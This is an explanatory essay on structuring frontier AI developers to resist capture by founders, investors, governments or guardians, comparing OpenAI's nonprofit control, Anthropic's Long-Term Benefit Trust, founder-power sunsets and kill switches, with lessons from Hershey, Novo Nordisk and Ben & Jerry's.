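# Designing an AI developer to resist capture: nonprofit control, declining founder power and kill switches

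## What capture means and what the three designs are meant to prevent

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, train the large general-purpose AI models on which many other products run. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual legal structures on the theory that a company working only for profit would make unsafe choices. At OpenAI a nonprofit controls the business, and at Anthropic a trust elects directors. Both structures belong to a wider set of proposals for organising an AI developer so that no founder, investor, government or overseer can take it over.

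Capture means that a person or group uses control of an AI developer to turn it from its stated purpose to their own ends. Control alone is not capture, so a founder who holds every vote but keeps the company to its purpose has not captured it, even though nobody could stop her if she changed her mind. Honest mistakes are not capture either. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss separates "conflict costs", the harm that follows when managers' interests differ from society's, from "competence costs", the harm that follows from honest misjudgement. A board that releases a dangerous model because it misread the test results needs better advice, but somebody has to be able to stop a board that releases the model to raise the value of its members' own shares.

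### The parts of a company

Investors, founders and employees hold shares in a company. A share normally carries a vote and a claim on profits. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The charter, the company's founding legal document, sets out which kinds of shares exist and what rights each carries. It can create a special class of shares that, for example, lets its holder elect directors while owning almost none of the company's economic value. Directors also owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors are generally expected to put shareholders' returns first when profit and safety conflict, though courts leave them a good deal of discretion.

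In a young company, control usually moves from founders to investors. Weiss describes the usual pattern, in which each venture capital fund that leads a major round takes a board seat, until founders and investors have equal numbers and a jointly chosen director breaks ties. Later the investors may hold a majority of seats. New shares also dilute the founders' votes. If a founder begins with all 1,000 shares and the company issues 500 new ones to investors in each of three rounds, she ends with 1,000 out of 2,500, or 40 per cent.

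A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn money but must spend any surplus on its mission, and its directors typically choose their own successors. In a trust, trustees hold property for somebody else's benefit. Anthropic uses a "purpose trust", in which trustees hold property for a stated cause instead. Here, "guardians" means nonprofit directors or trustees who hold power over a company to serve its mission rather than its investors.

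A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the people the company affects alongside shareholders' returns. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the form is weak by itself, because a company can use the public purpose as a pretext and the law will do little to stop it. Weiss, who is more comfortable with ordinary companies, also finds that the form adds little.

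The last part is specific to AI. A trained model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it. Because weights are stored as files, a departing executive or a thief can take a copy while the company keeps its own, and no charter term can recover the copy.

### Five possible captors

A founder or chief executive can capture a company through votes, but may also be able to do so without them. Investors in young companies base their decisions largely on the founding team, so a founder's threat to leave can frighten a board as much as a fund's refusal to invest. Founders also understand the technology better than almost any outside director, especially before there is a product for others to examine.

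Investors and commercial partners have board seats, vetoes and money. Venture capital funds pay in stages, which lets them attach conditions to the next payment. A large technology company may also supply the computing power. Weiss gives an example of how such a funder can harm society even when the guardians act honestly and care only about the public good. A safety feature would add 10 units to a product's value to society, but the company's only funder threatens to shut it down unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the guardians release it because closing the company would produce nothing, and society loses the extra 10. If the product would do net harm of 5 without the feature, they refuse and the company closes, so society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature. The example assumes that the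 company cannot find money elsewhere. A famous developer usually can, although OpenAI's investors gained bargaining power as its need for capital grew.

Staff with equity are less obvious captors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) calls people with large stakes in a startup's future profits "superstakeholders" and argues that they push OpenAI and Anthropic toward profit even where shareholders have limited formal power. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of the 700 employees threatened to resign, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), and he returned within days. The employees wrote that the board was not competent to oversee the company. Many of them also stood to gain from its growth, and an outsider cannot easily tell which motive led them to threaten to leave.

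A government can capture a developer by law, by contract or by taking it over. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that governments may become "the most dangerous actors of all" if they enter an arms race over military uses of AI. A government in such a race would have little reason to restrain the developer it depends on.

The last possible source of capture is the guardians themselves. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that OpenAI and Anthropic each raise billions of dollars from investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice. Guardians who choose their own successors face no shareholder votes or lawsuits, so they could pursue a private cause or their own importance for years. Fortune (2026), reporting on that work, counts only three companies that have ever installed guardians able to override investors,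 of which one ended in failure and another has already had a breakdown. That count uses a narrow definition, since nonprofit foundations quite often own and run businesses in Denmark and elsewhere in Europe. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these businesses generally perform as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk, though there is less evidence on their social performance. A board that answers to nobody therefore does not reliably go wrong, but little can correct it when it does.

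### Why capture of an AI developer may be worse

When a founder spends an ordinary company's money as his own, the other shareholders bear most of the loss. But the harms from AI that McDonnell and Rozenshtein list, from bad health advice to help with weapons of mass destruction, fall largely on people who own no shares and have no vote.

A more serious concern is that AI could replace the employees that anyone who captures a company would otherwise need. Employees can refuse orders, resign or talk to a newspaper, but a captor could do without most of them if an AI system could write the code, run the servers and monitor what happens on them. The same reasoning applies to coups, which have depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials. People who warn of an "AI-enabled coup" worry that a small group with exclusive control of a sufficiently capable model might need far fewer of them.

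The argument relies on the strong assumption that AI replaces people in the jobs where a refusal would matter, rather than just making them faster. Even then, the captor would depend on outside suppliers of chips, electricity and cloud computing, who could cut him off. The argument seems most convincing inside the company, where most of the work happens on computers, and more speculative for a whole state, whose police and soldiers act in the physical world. Even if it holds only inside the company, it is a problem for a designer. The mass refusal at OpenAI worked because the company could not run without its staff, and any safeguard that relies on a walkout weakens as models take over more of the work.

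### The three designs

One design gives legal control to guardians. A nonprofit or trust owns the controlling entity or holds a special class of shares, which lets it choose some or all of the company's directors. If the guardians have no stake in the profits, an investor who wants an earlier release can't force it by vote, and the guardians have no financial reason to agree to it. The design is meant to prevent capture by investors and, less directly, by a founder who would otherwise control the board. It doesn't prevent capture by the guardians themselves, because a nonprofit board that fills its own vacancies can shut out everyone else, not only investors, for decades.

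Another design reduces the founders' power over time. Founders start with control because they know the technology and a young company has to decide quickly, then lose it under rules they accepted at the beginning. A sunset clause is a charter term that ends or reduces someone's special voting power at a date, an event or an ownership threshold. Progressive decentralisation is a planned transfer of control in stages from the founding team to a wider body. This design is meant to prevent capture by a founder or chief executive who stays too long. It can leave the risk of capture by investors unchanged, or even increase it, since investors in an ordinary startup gain power when founders' votes shrink. A sunset clause that does not also settle who receives the power may only replace one captor with another.

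The remaining design, the kill switch, is for cases where prevention has failed and the leadership is already compromised. A halt mechanism gives someone the authority and the means to stop training, deployment or access to a model. A triggered release publishes code or weights when a defined event occurs. It may rely on escrow, in which a third party holds code, weights or keys and must hand them over on stated conditions. Requiring a quorum, say five of nine keyholders, prevents any one of them from acting alone. These powers are meant for use against a founder or board that uses the company for its own ends. They do little against a government, which can order keyholders within its borders to act or not to act. Release also carries a risk that halting does not, because it ends the captor's monopoly by giving the model to everyone, including people the company had good reason to refuse.

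### Two meanings of "kill switch"

A kill switch usually means a device that stops a machine, which for an AI developer would be a halt mechanism. Fried and Reiter instead use the term for a provision that lets a supermajority of Anthropic's investors "dump" the company's guardians. Anthropic calls the same provision a "failsafe". A plainer name is investor override, meaning the power of a large majority of stockholders to remove the guardians or take away their powers.

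A trust's power to halt a model can conflict with investors' power to remove the trustees. Suppose a trust orders a halt to a profitable model, and an investor override requires 75 per cent of the votes. Investors with that share can remove the trustees and restart the model. Holders of slightly more than 25 per cent can block the removal, so the halt depends on that many continuing to oppose it. Fried and Reiter explain Anthropic's override by the risk that guardians pose to the people whose money they control. The override makes sense as a defence against guardians who capture the company, but it also gives back to investors some of the power that the trust took from them.

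### The case for relying on regulation or ordinary shareholders

Several critics doubt that special structures are the best way to protect against capture. Weiss argues that ordinary Delaware companies can already do most of what these structures promise. Directors can defend spending on safety as good for long-term value, courts rarely second-guess them, and a charter or shareholder agreement can give a safety-minded shareholder a veto. Special structures also make it harder to attract capital and talent, a disadvantage that a celebrated company can bear but the median startup cannot. He concludes that a special structure alone is not a reliable reason to expect better conduct from a company.

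Much of this argument is persuasive about cost. On capture, it shows that managers are allowed to put safety first, but it doesn't show that they will, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein point to legal and social norms that push managers toward profit anyway. A veto held by a safety-minded shareholder would bind managers, but it is itself a small special structure, and its holder would need the same scrutiny as any guardian. Ordinary shareholder control offers real protection against a wayward founder or an unaccountable board, but none against the investors who exercise it.

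Competition might limit the damage, since customers and staff can leave a captured company for a rival. But it also weakens the people who oversee a careful company. Slowing down does society little good if competitors don't slow down too. Staff can also use rival job offers as leverage, as in 2023, when Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to resign credible.

Regulation can bind every developer in a country at once. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee, so that the safeguard would no longer depend on each company's goodwill. But regulators know less than the companies they oversee, those companies may come to dominate them, and development can move abroad. Regulation is weakest when the government itself is trying to capture the developer. McDonnell and Rozenshtein favour combining the two approaches.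 Regulators could supervise well-governed companies more lightly, or a federal agency could license developers and revoke the licence of an unsafe one. Government might also appoint one or a few directors, though never a majority. They concede that regulators might be reassured by a company's structure and do too little. That is a good reason not to supervise any company more lightly until its guardians have used their powers against real opposition.

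### Four tests

Anyone designing or judging one of these structures can ask who holds power, who can remove them, and on what grounds. The charter only partly shows who holds power, so Weiss suggests also asking who is most indispensable to the company's survival, which may be a cloud supplier with no seat on the board. Guardians whom nobody can remove may capture the company themselves, while those whom investors can easily remove are little more than advisers.

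Whether the holders of a power can use it well depends on what they can see and how quickly they can act. Trustees who learn about a new model only from the executives they are supposed to check will know only what those executives choose to tell them. If the trustees need thirty days' notice to call a vote, they cannot stop a release planned for next week.

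## Giving a nonprofit or trust legal control

Guardians may own an entire company, hold one share with special rights, or rely only on a sentence in the charter. Their legal rights determine whether they can replace a chief executive or only object to her. This section lists the instruments from strongest to weakest, though a company can combine several, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

### Full ownership

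A nonprofit that owns every share elects and removes every director, approves or refuses any merger or change to the charter, and receives all the dividends. There are no other shareholders to outvote or sue it. Fried and Reiter point to a few well-known companies with this arrangement or something close to it. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation has about 94 per cent of the equity, but a separate industrial trust casts 93 per cent of the votes, so the people who spend the profits don't control the company. In 2022 the family behind the clothing company Patagonia gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and all the non-voting shares to a nonprofit. The family still guides the company, the trust and the nonprofit, which shows that the same people can make the decisions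 for legally separate bodies.

A company wholly owned by a nonprofit or trust has no shares to sell to investors, so it must pay for its growth from profits, loans and gifts. Those probably won't be enough for a large AI developer. By its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. About $69.8 billion of that was due within twelve months. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, so a year at that rate would roughly cover those payments and leave nothing for salaries or other expenses. A wholly owned developer would have to borrow heavily, and its lenders could set their own conditions. Full ownership suits a smaller developer, or one that builds on other companies' models.

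### A voting majority

A shareholder with more than half the votes can normally elect the whole board, even if other people own most of the company's economic value. The Hershey Trust, for example, has roughly 80 per cent of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and appoints all its directors. Unlike a sole owner, a majority holder has fellow investors who can challenge some of its decisions, because Delaware courts can hold a controlling shareholder to legal duties towards them and the company.

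The main weakness is that issuing new shares dilutes the nonprofit's votes. If a nonprofit starts with a fraction *v* of the votes and new shares make up a fraction *f* of the enlarged company, it ends with *v*(1 − *f*). It keeps its majority only while *f* is below 1 − 1/(2*v*). A nonprofit with 55 per cent therefore loses its majority once new shares exceed about 9 per cent of the company, which can easily happen in a single funding round. One with 80 per cent keeps its majority until new shares reach 37.5 per cent. Giving the nonprofit's shares ten votes each slows the dilution but doesn't stop it.

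### A special share class

The rights of a special share class do not depend on how many shares anyone else holds, so issuing new shares does not dilute them. Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares and a nonprofit owns 26 of them. If the company sells 25 new shares to investors, a fifth of the enlarged total, the nonprofit's portion of the vote falls from 26 to 20.8 per cent. If the nonprofit also holds a special share with the right to appoint the board, it still appoints as many directors as before. The table continues the example through two more rounds of the same proportion. Each share carries one vote unless the table states otherwise.

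| What the nonprofit holds | At the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of shares | 55.0% of votes | 44.0% | 35.2% | 28.2% |
| 26% of shares | 26.0% of votes | 20.8% | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| 26% of shares, ten votes each | 77.8% of votes | 72.4% | 66.6% | 60.6% |
| One special share that appoints the board | Whole board | Whole board | Whole board | Whole board |

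The nonprofit may not notice the loss of ordinary votes if it watches only the value of its holding. If the company was worth $400 billion before the first round and investors paid $100 billion for their shares, the nonprofit's holding was worth $104 billion both before the round (26 per cent of $400 billion) and after it (20.8 per cent of $500 billion).

Issuing shares to a government dilutes a nonprofit's stake, just as issuing them to investors does. In July 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of early talks about the stake. If OpenAI issued new shares to provide it, a 26 per cent holder would drop to 24.7 per cent, but the dilution would again not affect a class right to appoint directors.

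Most weaknesses in a class right come from careless drafting. For example, if guardians elect four of seven directors but the other shareholders can add and fill five more seats, the guardians end up with four of twelve. Before Anthropic's listing, its charter prevented this by requiring its trust's consent to any change in the number of directors, unless the trust elected at least half of any new ones. Two extra seats would then give a trust with four of seven directors at least five of nine, and it would keep its majority however many seats were added. A drafter also has to prevent the other shareholders from cancelling the class, converting it into ordinary stock, or moving the business into a new company where the class has no rights.

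Even a well-drafted class right only lets guardians choose directors, not run the company. They may have no say when shareholders vote on other matters, such as a merger.

### A veto over listed decisions

Guardians with a veto can block certain decisions, typically changes to the company's purpose, mergers and sales of major assets, without having to elect directors. A veto is useful against a captor who needs to take a visible, formal step, such as selling the company to an ally. It is much less useful against one who runs the company badly, because guardians cannot use it to dismiss an executive, start a safety programme or insist on a bigger testing budget. They can try to trade their consent to a merger for these things, but that only works when the board wants a merger.

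The list itself may leave a loophole. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and kept control of operational and financial matters. In 2021 the board announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever responded the next year by giving the licensee everything he needed to sell the ice cream there in perpetuity. Unilever used its power over one subject to reverse the result of a decision the board had made under another. An AI developer's guardians could face the same problem if they could veto releasing a model but not licensing its weights to a partner, who could then release it.

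### A mission clause alone

The weakest instrument is a statement of purpose in the charter that nobody in particular has the job of defending. Delaware's statute does not specify how a public benefit corporation's directors should weigh profit, the public purpose and the interests of the people affected, and Fried and Reiter note that the courts have offered no guidance either. Directors could weigh the three equally, or give profit 20 per cent of the weight, or 90 per cent. A decision meets the legal standard if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, and at least one person of sound judgment might have approved it.

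Few people can sue to enforce the clause. Directors owe the duty to the company and its stockholders, so members of the public harmed by the company cannot sue under it. Until the company lists its shares, even stockholders must own at least 2 per cent of them to sue. The clause therefore puts little pressure on directors who do not already want to resist investors.

OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Fried and Reiter expect this rule to apply widely, since most AI projects raise some question of safety. But the directors first decide whether a question is about safety, so a board that wanted to favour profit could describe an early release as a commercial matter.

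### OpenAI: control kept, after a plan to give it up

OpenAI has used or considered most of these instruments. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and for some years it ran on donations. Its directors came to think donations would never pay for their plans. In 2019, they moved the business and its employees into a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control to allow a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

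The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and any further returns would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". In the same restructuring, the nonprofit dropped the words about financial return from its mission, which shows that a mission clause offers little protection if it is easy to change.

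In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace the subsidiary with a public benefit corporation that had no profit cap. The nonprofit would become a "significant" shareholder without control. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on a for-profit corporation without a cap. Under the plan, only the nonprofit's minority stake, which later share sales could dilute, and the general duties of a public benefit corporation would have protected the mission. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed, OpenAI abandoned the transfer of control. The nonprofit kept control of the board, but OpenAI still removed the profit cap.

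The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26 per cent of the company and a warrant, which gave it the right to acquire more shares if the company reached a certain valuation. Microsoft held 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors together held 47 per cent.

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, not its 26 per cent stake. As long as it owns at least one Class N share, it has a majority of the votes in elections of directors and it alone may appoint them, so it could sell or give away nearly all its wealth and still choose the board. It can also veto changes to the company's public purpose, certain major transactions and sales of material assets. Its safety committee can block a model's release.

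Other shareholders can remove some directors, but only if holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation agree, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes followed ownership, Microsoft would have held about 36 per cent of the votes outside the Foundation at the restructuring (27 of 74 percentage points), enough to block any removal. The Foundation could also fill any empty seats with whomever it liked. Fried and Reiter reasonably conclude that the power to remove directors is worth little.

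Estimates of the Foundation's wealth vary with the date and with what they include. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) put its 26 per cent stake at around $130 billion in March 2026. In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gave a higher figure for the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, but did not name its source. If the shares still amounted to 26 per cent of OpenAI, their value implies a company worth about $539 billion. Investors in a March 2026 funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Ziady. At that valuation, 26 per cent would be worth about $222 billion, or somewhat less if the round diluted the Foundation's stake.

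A holding of this size pays for the Foundation's charitable work, but it also gives the guardians a reason to care about the share price. If they blocked a release and the shares fell by a tenth from their value at the end of 2025, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion, roughly 340 times the $41 million or so it gave away that year. The Foundation's directors would lose none of their own money, but they would have less to spend on causes they favour, and the Foundation has already pledged $25 billion to health and to protection against the risks of AI. Fried and Reiter expect this to make the guardians a little less willing to sacrifice profit.

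### Anthropic: control without ownership

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to avoid that incentive. It is a purpose trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company created a special class of shares, Class T, at the end of its third large funding round and gave them all to the trust. Class T shares pay no dividends and would receive nothing if the company were wound up, so the trust would lose no money if a safety decision halved Anthropic's value. The trust also has no fortune to give away, and relies on the company for a modest budget to cover its expenses.

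*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the trust's legal designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Fried and Reiter found in the charter that the trust could elect a second director in May 2026 or once the company had raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027 or once it had raised $6 billion, whichever came first in each case. Anthropic passed both amounts well before those dates, and in February 2026 it raised $30 billion in a single round.

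The charter gave the trust its majority on a set date or once the company had raised a set amount, whichever came first. If it had required both, the trust would still have been waiting for its majority when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The date meant that the trust would have gained its majority in 2027 even if the company had struggled to raise money. But the last two stages were only $1 billion apart, which was too close to give anyone much experience of the trust with two directors before it gained a third.

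Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven, with four seats for the trust, and this was still the arrangement at the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock in the company's filing, only one of them for sale. A separate founders' share, Class F, carries a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The class labels are not standard across companies. At OpenAI, Class N controls the board, whereas Anthropic intends its Class N mainly for business partners and gives it no general voting rights.

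The listing itself did not weaken the trust, whose one Class T share counted for as much after Anthropic sold about 980 million shares to the public as it had before. Anthropic told prospective investors that the special voting rights do not depend on an economic stake and that new shares will not dilute them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which cited CNBC.

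Choosing a majority of directors does not let the trust run the company itself. According to NDTV Profit, the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to vote him out. Those directors hold four of the seven seats, so all four would have to agree unless another director joined them. If one refused, the trustees could remove that director, elect a replacement and ask for another vote, but this would take time and give everyone warning.

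The four directors elected by the trust may not vote together. In April 2026 they included Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Without her, the trust's directors held three of the seven seats, short of a majority. Under the charter in force before the listing, certain decisions also needed the approval of either a particular investor-elected director or at least 61 per cent of the board. Four of seven is 57 per cent, so the trust's directors could block those decisions but could not pass them alone. The agreement listing those decisions is not public, and the rule could have applied to minor matters or to nearly everything important.

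The trust also has fewer vetoes than the OpenAI Foundation. The same charter entitled the trust to five days' notice of certain major transactions, but it depended on its directors to stop them. Its powers are also subject to the investor override.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from some rules, including the requirement for an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Anthropic was using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Stock exchanges grant the exemption because they assume a controlling shareholder can protect its own interests. But the trust has no financial stake in Anthropic, and its control has removed a safeguard against management.

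Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If someone who didn't share the company's mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions would be the last safeguard, and the new holder would choose most of the directors who interpret them.

### What Hershey and Novo Nordisk can teach

Boards that choose their own members have long controlled two large listed companies, Hershey and Novo Nordisk. The Hershey Trust supports a school for children, and its trustees choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. Investors buy shares in both companies even though they have little prospect of controlling them.

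Fried and Reiter argue that these arrangements work because mission and profit rarely clash. The Hershey trustees must keep money flowing to the school, and they would breach that duty by appointing directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The Danish foundation must give Novo Nordisk a stable basis for its business, support medical research and diabetes care in hospitals, and fund scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Most of this requires money from the company, so the foundation does well when other shareholders do well. An AI developer's guardians, by contrast, may have to stop the company from selling its most profitable product.

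The argument explains a good deal, but some conflict remains. A foundation that exists partly to keep a company stable may turn down a takeover bid 40 per cent above the market price, which fulfils its purpose but denies the other shareholders that premium. Fried and Reiter themselves observe that the foundation's control discourages takeover bids and activist investors. They also cite the legal scholars Klick and Sitkoff, who found that trust control at Hershey had costs for other investors, because directors can be expected to follow the wishes of the people who run the trust. Both problems are less serious than a fight over whether to sell the product, but they show that guardians and investors can want different things without the company collapsing.

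Ben & Jerry's also fits the argument poorly, but for the opposite reason. Its mission conflicted with its owner's interests, yet the two sides settled their disputes in private for about two decades before the public breakdown. A sharp conflict of purpose therefore does not make failure immediate, or perhaps even inevitable. There are too few cases to estimate how likely failure is.

Mozilla, Patagonia and Bosch avoid the conflict in another way. Their missions may well cost them money, but they have no outside investors to object. A frontier AI developer with a strong safety mission can rely on neither solution, because it needs vast amounts of money from investors and may have to disappoint them. The Hershey and Novo Nordisk cases are good evidence that legal control can last for a long time in a publicly traded company, but they are little evidence of whether guardians would use it to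 give up a large profit.

OpenAI's Foundation has moved some way towards the Hershey pattern, since it now depends on the company's value to fund its grants. That should make relations with investors easier, but it also makes the Foundation a less dependable check on the temptation its control is supposed to guard against.

### Obstacles for a new adopter

American tax law makes some of these structures hard for a charity to copy. Section 4943 of the tax code generally limits a private foundation, a charity usually funded by a single family or company, to 20 per cent of a business's voting stock, counting shares held by the foundation's insiders. The tax authorities normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, so a special class of shares that appoints most of the board does not avoid the limit. A foundation that owns an entire business is exempt if it meets several further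 conditions, but a founder usually can't give a family foundation 51 per cent of the votes and sell the rest to investors.

Public charities, which draw their support more widely or run institutions such as schools, generally escape this limit. They still have to use their assets for charitable purposes and must not let insiders profit at the charity's expense. Other adopters avoid charity law. Anthropic uses a noncharitable trust, and Patagonia's non-voting shares went to a kind of nonprofit that can engage in more politics than a charity can. Adopters outside charity law lose the oversight of the state officials who enforce it. Those officials were the reason OpenAI's nonprofit kept control in 2025.

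The directors of an existing nonprofit must also value what it already has, because if it gives up control or a claim on future profits, it must receive something of equal worth. The profit cap at OpenAI shows how hard this can be. In an invented example, a company's investors may receive at most $100 billion, and anything above that goes to the nonprofit. The company has a 90 per cent chance of being worth $50 billion and a 10 per cent chance of being worth $1,000 billion.

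The nonprofit has a 10 per cent chance of $900 billion, so its expected share is $90 billion. The investors' expected share is $55 billion, which gives the nonprofit 62 per cent of the total. If the chance of the great success is only 2 per cent, the expected shares are $18 billion and $51 billion, and the nonprofit has 26 per cent. The nonprofit's fair share of the company therefore depends heavily on one uncertain forecast. The 26 per cent figure matches OpenAI's actual percentage only by coincidence. Control is also worth something, but it has no regular market price. The executives and investors are best able to make the forecast, but they would gain from a low estimate, so a nonprofit in this position needs its own valuers, whose fee does not depend on the deal closing.

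A new company can avoid most of the valuation problem by creating the special class before it sells shares to outsiders. At that point the founders have all the votes, and nobody has paid for rights that the change would take away. Investors must then accept the arrangement, and they may refuse. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, which seems right for ordinary startups.

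The evidence from well-known developers is more encouraging. SoftBank's condition concerned the cap on profits, and OpenAI went on raising money under a nonprofit that appoints the entire board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* told prospective buyers that public shareholders would not have the final say on the board majority or on general votes. Anthropic still priced its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set days earlier, and raised about $81.3 billion from the public offering. We can't tell from the price what investors would have paid for the same company with ordinary votes, and they were willing to buy partly because of the investor override. Still, these investors seem to mind a limit on their profits more than a limit on their votes, at least while the company is growing quickly and the nonprofit or trust has not yet cost them anything.

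## Choosing the guardians and keeping them independent

The guardians control the special share, veto or voting majority that comes with their seats. Someone who wants to capture the developer but can't change its charter may therefore try to replace the guardians, or leave honest ones in place but deny them the money and information they need.

### Who appoints them

Founders often choose the first guardians, who will later oversee them. They know who understands and shares the company's purpose, but they may also favor friends. A founder can reduce this problem by appointing the first group only for a short term, but the founder's influence may outlast that term if the group picks its own successors.

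The trustees of Anthropic's trust choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. The main advantage is that an investor, a founder or a government cannot gain a seat by winning a vote. But a faction can entrench itself. On a board of nine, five allies can fill each vacancy with another ally until they hold all nine seats. Consultation also lets executives comment on the people who will oversee them, and trustees who want a good working relationship may avoid candidates the executives dislike.

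An outside appointer, such as a court, a university or a scientific academy, can break up a faction among the guardians. But it has to know enough about AI to choose well, and keep caring about the task even though it gains little from it. It also gives anyone trying to capture the developer another target, which is most worrying when the appointer is part of a government that wants the technology.

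If guardians are elected, their voters can replace them. Danish law entitles employees to elect half as many directors as the shareholders do, so if shareholders elect eight, staff can elect four more. Employees see things that outsiders miss, but at an AI developer many of them own equity and would gain from faster growth. An electorate of users or citizens would not have that conflict, but it would be hard to define, and a small organised group could win if few people voted.

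A designer can combine these methods. Suppose existing guardians choose three of seven members, outside bodies choose two and employees elect two. No group chooses the four members needed for a majority, so anyone trying to capture the board has to win over members chosen by at least two groups. This protection can fail if an appointer leaves seats empty. Without the two outside members, for example, the three chosen by existing guardians are a majority of the remaining five. The rules should therefore set a deadline after which somebody else fills an empty seat.

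Vacancies have already been a problem at Anthropic. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* described a trust of five members in December 2023. Two of them, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left by the following spring, and the others did not replace them immediately. If only serving trustees count towards a majority, two of the three remaining trustees could then have chosen the directors the trust appoints.

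The trust also took time to build its majority on the company's board. In December 2023 it chose one of five directors, and by April 2026 it had four of seven. TheWrap reported that Anthropic had raised $7 billion by the earlier date, more than the $6 billion at which the charter entitled the trust to a third director. Investors often pay in instalments, so that total may include money the company had not received, and it does not prove that the trustees neglected their powers. In October 2026 the chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Cuéllar's background is in law and international affairs. Financial Express reported that the November prospectus described five trustees as the intended number, which leaves room for further vacancies.

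### Ben & Jerry's

The fullest record of self-appointed guardians in conflict with an owner comes from Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter reconstruct it largely from contracts, court filings and news reports. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss, which is a reason for some caution about their judgments, but less about the order of events.

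When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of eleven. Unilever filled two of the seats, one of them with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. The board could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity, and it directed the company's philanthropy. Unilever kept all other powers, and every employee reported directly or indirectly to the chief executive.

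During two decades without a public dispute, the directors approved ice-cream flavours that supported progressive causes. By their own account, they also persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. At times they considered suing over alleged breaches of the agreement, but did not.

Anuradha Mittal became chair in 2018. Two years later the board told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements beyond the 1967 borders. Israeli law does not allow a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so the Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not stop selling in the settlements and keep selling in Israel. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive had the company add that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors, who did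 not control the company's website, sent their own statement to NBC.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. The company had also published disappointing results at about that time, so the boycott cannot explain the whole fall and may explain only a small part of it.

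Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew version of the brand. The independent directors sued in July, after the transfer had closed. They settled that December in return for $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and a promise to buy Palestinian almonds. A later amendment set the almond purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

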